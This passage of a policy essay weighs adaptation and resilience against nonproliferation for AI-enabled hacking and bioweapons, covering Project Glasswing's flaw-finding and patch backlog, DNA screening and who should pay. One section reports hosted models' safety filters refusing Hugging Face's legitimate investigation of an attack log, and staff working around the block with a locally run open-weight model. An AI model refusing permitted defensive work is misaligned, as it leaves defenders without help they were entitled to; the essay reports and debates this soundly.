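*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), published a year before Toner's essay, sorts possible preparations by the point at which each interrupts a harm. A developer creates a capability, the capability spreads, somebody uses it dangerously, the use causes an initial harm, and further damage follows. Most AI policy targets the first two steps. Adaptation assumes those will happen and targets the rest, much as people build flood barriers on the assumption that some climate change will happen.

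People can adapt in three ways, each of which lowers one term in the earlier formula for expected harm. They can avoid the harmful use by making it difficult or by credibly threatening to punish it, which lowers *p* (the chance that an actor attacks). They can defend against the use so that an attempt does less initial harm, which lowers *s* (the share of attacks that get through). They can remedy the harm so that less damage follows, which lowers *D* (the damage each successful attack does).

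Bernardi and colleagues apply the scheme to several threats, two of which are in this table.

| | Terrorists use AI to attack a power grid | Institutions leave too many decisions to AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Avoid** | Countries agree to trace and prosecute attackers | The law limits automation in high-stakes roles until the systems have proved trustworthy |
| **Defend** | Operators use AI to find and fix flaws, and warn one another of attacks | People have to approve major decisions, and auditors check them |
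| **Remedy** | Hospitals have backup power, and cities rehearse restarting the grid | Government agencies remove the AI from its role |

Remedies for an attack on the grid, such as a hospital's generator, work equally well whichever model the attackers used and however far behind the frontier it was. The remedy in the right-hand column is weaker because it assumes that an agency still has the power to remove the AI. The framework is therefore more useful for dangers that depend on capability than for losing control of the strongest system.

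Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation as a cycle in which society identifies a risk, chooses a response, carries it out, measures the result and starts again. Their main worry is that AI may produce new risks faster than institutions can complete one cycle. Societies took decades to act against smoking after its harms were widely understood.

### A budget for six months

The most hopeful idea in this literature is that the leaders' models could protect everyone. Frontier models find the weak points in important software, defenders repair them, and by the time weaker copies spread, there is much less left for them to exploit. Bernardi and colleagues recommend that governments encourage this. It works only under four conditions:

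- Somebody recognizes the capability soon after it appears.
- The people who make the repairs have access to the model, or at least to its findings.
- They finish within the lag.
- Defence can win in the domain, meaning that a repair exists and still holds when attackers get better models.

The third condition depends on how much of the lag is left for repairs. If it takes one month to recognize a new hacking ability and two more to find the flaws it could exploit, the time left is the lag minus three months.

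| Lag | Recognize the capability | Find the weak points | Left for repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1 month | 2 months | 1 month |
| 6 months | 1 month | 2 months | 3 months |
| 10 months | 1 month | 2 months | 7 months |

Cutting the lag by a third, from six months to four, cuts the time for repairs by two thirds. In practice, defenders would start repairing the first flaws while still looking for others, so they would have somewhat more time for repairs than this calculation implies.

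Repairs also happen in stages, and testers and security companies have measured several of them.

| Stage | Time |
|---|---|
| Developers write a fix for a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview | 2 weeks on average |
| Mozilla ships a published Firefox fix to users | 19 days (median) |
| Windows Autopatch, a managed update service, offers an update to 90% of a fleet | 7 days |
| Organizations completely fix a flaw that attackers are known to exploit | 43 days (median) |

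Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) give the Firefox and Windows figures in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, and consider both products faster to update than most. Industrial controllers and medical devices are slower because many can be updated only by the manufacturer or during scheduled maintenance. The last figure is from Verizon's annual report on data breaches. According to IT Brew's *By the numbers*, it rose from 32 days the year before, while the number of such flaws that a typical organization had to fix rose from 11 to 16.

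Writing a fix takes two weeks, shipping it takes 19 days and installing it takes 43 days, for a total of about two and a half months. That fits into a six-month lag with two weeks to spare, but not into a four-month lag. The total is rough because it combines different kinds of software, and a median is a lenient measure when one unrepaired machine can let an attacker in. Officials at CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, quoted by CyberScoop, cite Verizon's finding that organizations completely fixed only 26% of the flaws on the agency's list of exploited vulnerabilities in 2025, down from 38% a year earlier. CPO Magazine points out that Verizon's data end in October 2025, so they predate the large number of flaws that AI found in 2026.

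Epoch AI found in October that an open-weight model can exploit published fixes before users receive them, so the time available to install a fix can be much shorter than the lag between developers.

The easiest way for defenders to save time is to repair the most important flaws first. CISA now gives federal agencies three days to deal with the most urgent flaws. When it studied one large agency, only 1% of the flaws were that urgent, and 60% could wait until the next system upgrade. A defender who can tell which flaws matter may need only a small fraction of the time it would take to repair them all.

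Recognition can also start earlier. The month in the budget begins when a model is announced, but the developer knows about the model before then. If Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February, as Cloutier and colleagues suppose, defenders told then would have gained about seven weeks. Telling a government agency and a few software makers about a new ability while it is still private lengthens the buffer without withholding anything from anyone.

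### What Project Glasswing found and repaired

Anthropic tried the idea on a large scale with Project Glasswing, which gave selected defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview in early April 2026. The first group had about 50 partners, mostly companies and nonprofits whose software supports much of the internet. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that most partners each found hundreds of serious flaws in the first month. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6.

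Companies that own their code can repair it quickly. When Anthropic released a security tool based on a weaker public model, customers used it to fix more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Open-source software is much harder to repair, because volunteers maintain a lot of it and somebody has to check each finding before sending it to them. By 22 May, maintainers had fixed 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported, and some had asked the company to slow down.

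Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, objected that almost none of the flaws had a fix and that Anthropic was asking the public to trust it without details. Some of the secrecy is justified. By convention, finders give a software maker about 90 days before they publish a flaw, so that attackers don't learn of it first. Anthropic has since published details of flaws whose waiting period is over. It also posts a cryptographic fingerprint of each flaw it hasn't yet detailed, so that outsiders can later check that it hasn't changed its account.

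Schneier's complaint about repairs still holds. An Anthropic dashboard (2026) gives the totals for open-source software on 2 November, covering all of the company's models and all severity levels.

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Models flag a possible flaw | 37,966 |
| Outside security firms review it | 6,376 |
| The firms confirm that it is real | 6,009 |
| Anthropic reports it to the maintainers | 5,087 |
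| Maintainers acknowledge the report | 3,635 |
| Maintainers release a fix | 629 |

(About 3,200 of the reported flaws went straight to maintainers without an outside review.)

Maintainers had fixed about one reported flaw in eight. Even if all 629 fixes came after April, the rate was about 90 a month, and fixing the other 4,458 would take roughly four more years. The true position is probably better, because many reports are recent, some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and many of the flaws aren't serious. But with nearly 38,000 possible flaws found and 629 fixed, the budget's two months for finding weak points look generous, and its one to three months for repairing them look far too short. People are the bottleneck in both checking and repair, so a model that is better at finding flaws only adds to the backlog.

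The first partners in Anthropic's Project Glasswing included few from power, water or healthcare. In June, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the company added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries, which improved coverage of those industries. It chose partners whose failure would do the most damage, and estimates that a major attack on most of them could affect over 100 million people. That is a sensible way to use limited places, but only about 200 partners had the strongest tools, and Anthropic thinks hundreds of thousands of organizations and researchers will probably need them.

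A small hospital may not need Mythos. Most of its software comes from outside suppliers, and if they find and fix the flaws, the hospital only has to install the updates. Wider access to Mythos would help suppliers and maintainers most. The hospital needs staff who can restart a server without endangering patients, and access to AI won't provide them.

In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months. For finding flaws, the buffer lasted less than five months, until GLM-5.3 came out in August. GLM-5.3 is still weaker than the leading models at exploiting flaws, so the forecast may yet prove right for hacking as a whole. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai gave selected security partners early access before it published the weights. But the partners had only two weeks, about as long as it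 takes to write one fix.

After the release of a smaller GLM-5.3, the software developer jyn argued that Glasswing and Daybreak, a similar project, were running out of time, and that the hard part left was deploying the fixes. The November figures support this. Glasswing has made Firefox and the other products of its larger partners safer, but it hasn't shown that leaders can protect everyone before a capability spreads.

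### A defender that the best models refused

Even a defender who pays for access to a model can be blocked from using it. After the July break-in at Hugging Face, the company's staff wanted to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events, and they first sent the material to leading hosted models. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the log contained many real attack commands and the filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

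The staff then ran GLM-5.2, a follower's open-weight model, on their own computers to investigate the incident, which had involved a leader's closed model. GLM-5.2 helped them work out the sequence of events, list the passwords and keys the intruders had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. The work took hours instead of the usual days, and the staff didn't have to send the stolen credentials in the log outside the company.

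Hugging Face drew the narrow lesson that defenders should prepare for an emergency by choosing and testing a model they can run themselves. It added that the episode was no argument against safeguards on hosted models. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, went further in an interview for Forlini's *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (2026), saying that defenders need the same capabilities as attackers and that open source is the fastest way to provide them. So did David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, who saw no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle. After OpenAI admitted its part, Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) quoted Delangue calling for "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere."

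The narrow lesson seems right. Reading a log takes a competent model that doesn't refuse, and GLM-5.2 was good enough although it was months behind the frontier. The case supports having such a model available, but not publishing every later one, and Delangue's company depends on open models for its business. Open weights also aren't the only solution. Anthropic lets verified security professionals use its models without some of the safeguards, which would have solved the problem if Hugging Face had arranged it beforehand. A company with its own model can start at once, without having to apply for access during an intrusion, provided that it has the hardware and people who know how to use it.

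### Biology needs more than a buffer

In biology, the idea that leaders can protect everyone fails mainly on the fourth condition, because doctors can't vaccinate people against a virus that nobody has made yet. Leicht and Phillips-Robins think the United States will not be able to build its defences after it has developed models that make biological weapons easier to produce.

COVID-19 gives a sense of how long a defence can take to prepare. Scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and Moderna designed its vaccine within days. Regulators authorized the first vaccines for general use in December, almost eleven months after the genome came out, and most of the world waited longer. Nearly all of that time went to trials and manufacturing, so a highly capable AI model could speed up vaccine design, which was already quick, but help much less with the other steps. Open-weight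 models usually trail the leading models by less than eleven months. A defence that took that long would therefore tend to arrive after the capability had spread, even if work began on the day the capability first appeared.

Most biological defences therefore have to work against many possible diseases, and governments have to build them in advance.

| Measure | Purpose | When the work has to happen |
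|---|---|---|
| Screening of DNA orders | Avoid: a buyer can't easily get the genetic material for a dangerous microbe | Before the first attempt, at every supplier |
| Disease detection | Defend: officials notice an outbreak while it is small | Before the outbreak, and then continuously |
| Protective equipment | Defend: health workers and others avoid infection | Before the outbreak, because hospitals ran short within weeks in 2020 |
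| Vaccines and treatments | Remedy: fewer of those exposed fall ill or die | Factories and broad-spectrum drugs beforehand, specific vaccines afterwards |

Screening DNA orders is probably the best of these defences when dangerous capabilities spread but a few developers keep the lead, because even an attacker with a very good model needs the material. Companies that make DNA to order compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. But an attacker needs only one careless supplier, and a list of known dangers can miss a new one. The Biden executive order that President Trump revoked included screening rules.

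The other defences also remain unfinished. In July 2026, Leicht and Phillips-Robins still listed screening, disease surveillance and stockpiles of protective equipment among the defences governments may need to set up. Toner's 2025 list also includes drugs that work against whole families of viruses, a universal flu vaccine, and factories that can quickly switch to a new vaccine. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Kapoor and Narayanan propose an inexpensive test in which trusted experts try to make dangerous compounds with AI's help and report where the controls failed.

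Much of the buffer may already be gone for one capability, helping novices create known pathogens. In 2025 Toner thought it was clear that models would soon be able to do this, and that the buffer had therefore started. gpt-oss's high score on laboratory knowledge later that year suggests she was right. Although a test score is a long way from a working weapon, this is a clear warning for any government that was waiting for one.

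### Nonproliferation or resilience

Both camps agree that AI makes some attacks easier, but they disagree about how much a government should do to keep the capability scarce.

Kapoor and Narayanan object to what they call extraordinary interventions. An intervention is more extraordinary the more it restricts people because of harms that haven't happened yet, burdens people who aren't responsible for those harms, and bypasses normal lawmaking. The June order on Fable 5 arguably did all three, since it responded to a feared misuse, burdened a developer and its customers, and was issued as a letter.

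Such measures can be justified, but it seems easy to underestimate what they require. Nuclear nonproliferation has needed an international inspectorate, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force, even with a physical bottleneck to exploit. Without such a bottleneck, a government serious about AI would have to restrict open weights, then hosted access, and perhaps the movement of researchers. It would also have to start again with the next dangerous technology. If all this gains only a few months, the effort is better put into resilience. Relying on a single barrier could even make things worse, because a society with no other defences would be exposed if a breakthrough made training cheap.

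Software security has been through something similar. Fuzzers, programs that feed random input to other software until it crashes, have for years been far better than people at finding some kinds of flaw, and anyone can download them. Defenders used them more effectively than attackers did. That is encouraging, but the comparison is limited because a fuzzer still needs a skilled person to turn the crash into an attack, whereas GLM-5.3 can do that part as well.

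Restrictions on AI capabilities can be selective and temporary. In *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, Anderljung and Hazell prefer measures that act later in the chain from capability to harm where those are enough, since limiting a capability also hinders its good uses. They think such limits are most justified when the potential harm is especially large, when other measures don't work well alone, and when the capability can be restricted without affecting much else. Biological weapons meet all three conditions fairly well. Hacking meets them less well, because most attacks do limited damage and the skill is hard to separate from ordinary programming.

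One reply to Toner, and to Kapoor and Narayanan, is that the buffers are too short, and the Glasswing figures support this. But a short buffer is also a reason to combine the two policies. The time needed to recognize a capability and find the weak points stays the same, so every extra month goes to repairs. A two-month delay before release raises the repair time from three months to five if the lag is six months, and from one month to three if the lag is four months. Modest delays are therefore worth most when buffers are shortest, provided that defenders use them and no other follower publishes in the meantime.

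A harsher restriction can shorten the buffer instead. Leicht and Phillips-Robins warn that, after what happened in June, a developer that finds dangerous biological abilities in its next model might hesitate to tell the government. Officials would then lose the weeks before release, the easiest part of the buffer to gain.

Another reply is that resilience protects people unequally. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves name schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies as badly defended. While criminals lack a capability, a badly defended clinic is as safe from it as a well-defended bank. Once the capability spreads, the clinic is an easy target, while the bank has had months to prepare. This inequality, which has as much to do with money as with AI, seems the strongest objection to relying on resilience alone.

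Some capabilities may favour attack however long people have to prepare. This is plausible for engineered viruses, and no one can be sure what else it applies to. For those capabilities, narrow, lasting limits are worth considerable inconvenience. For hacking, short delays and a much larger repair effort look better than attempting permanent control, which GLM-5.3 has already made impossible for capabilities at its level.

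The two camps may also disagree less than they seem to. Toner finds that many people who call for nonproliferation really want to delay open releases by a year or two and stop China from stealing American models. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that tests before release can give defenders useful time, and they regard export controls on chips as a modest measure. The hardest problem for their own position is that governments have done so little to build resilience. An official can restrict a company with one letter, but resilience needs legislators, agencies, companies and local authorities to work together for years. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the American federal government isn't known for this.

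### Who should pay

Kapoor and Narayanan see it as an advantage of resilience that it places no burden on AI companies. But the burden still falls on someone, and currently that is often the person least able to bear it. For example, a volunteer who maintains a widely used program now has hundreds of reports to read, despite having done nothing to create the new danger.

The repairs themselves would be cheap by the industry's standards. If each of the 4,458 reported but unrepaired flaws took an engineer two full weeks, and an engineer cost $200,000 a year, the total would be under $40 million. That is less than half a percent of Anthropic's estimated spending on computing in the third quarter of 2026. The total excludes the tens of thousands of possible flaws that nobody has reviewed, as well as installation, which costs far more. Still, a lack of money is clearly not why the reported flaws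 remain unrepaired.

A developer that finds flaws in other people's software should therefore pay to have them checked and to have fixes drafted. Anthropic already does some of this: it hired six security firms to review findings and supports an Open Source Security Foundation project that helps maintainers. Software companies should pay to repair their own products, since they sold them. A levy on AI developers could fund more, but it can't be the only source, because an American levy would not cover Z.ai and Moonshot, whose releases determine how long defenders have to prepare.

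Governments should pay for defences at organizations that can't afford their own, such as schools, rural hospitals and small water companies. Bernardi and colleagues also call for contributions from philanthropists and companies, who may well act faster than governments. Biological defence, however, is mostly a public responsibility. Everyone benefits from having masks and vaccine factories ready when an epidemic starts, but no company can make money from masks stored for ten years or a factory that stands idle.
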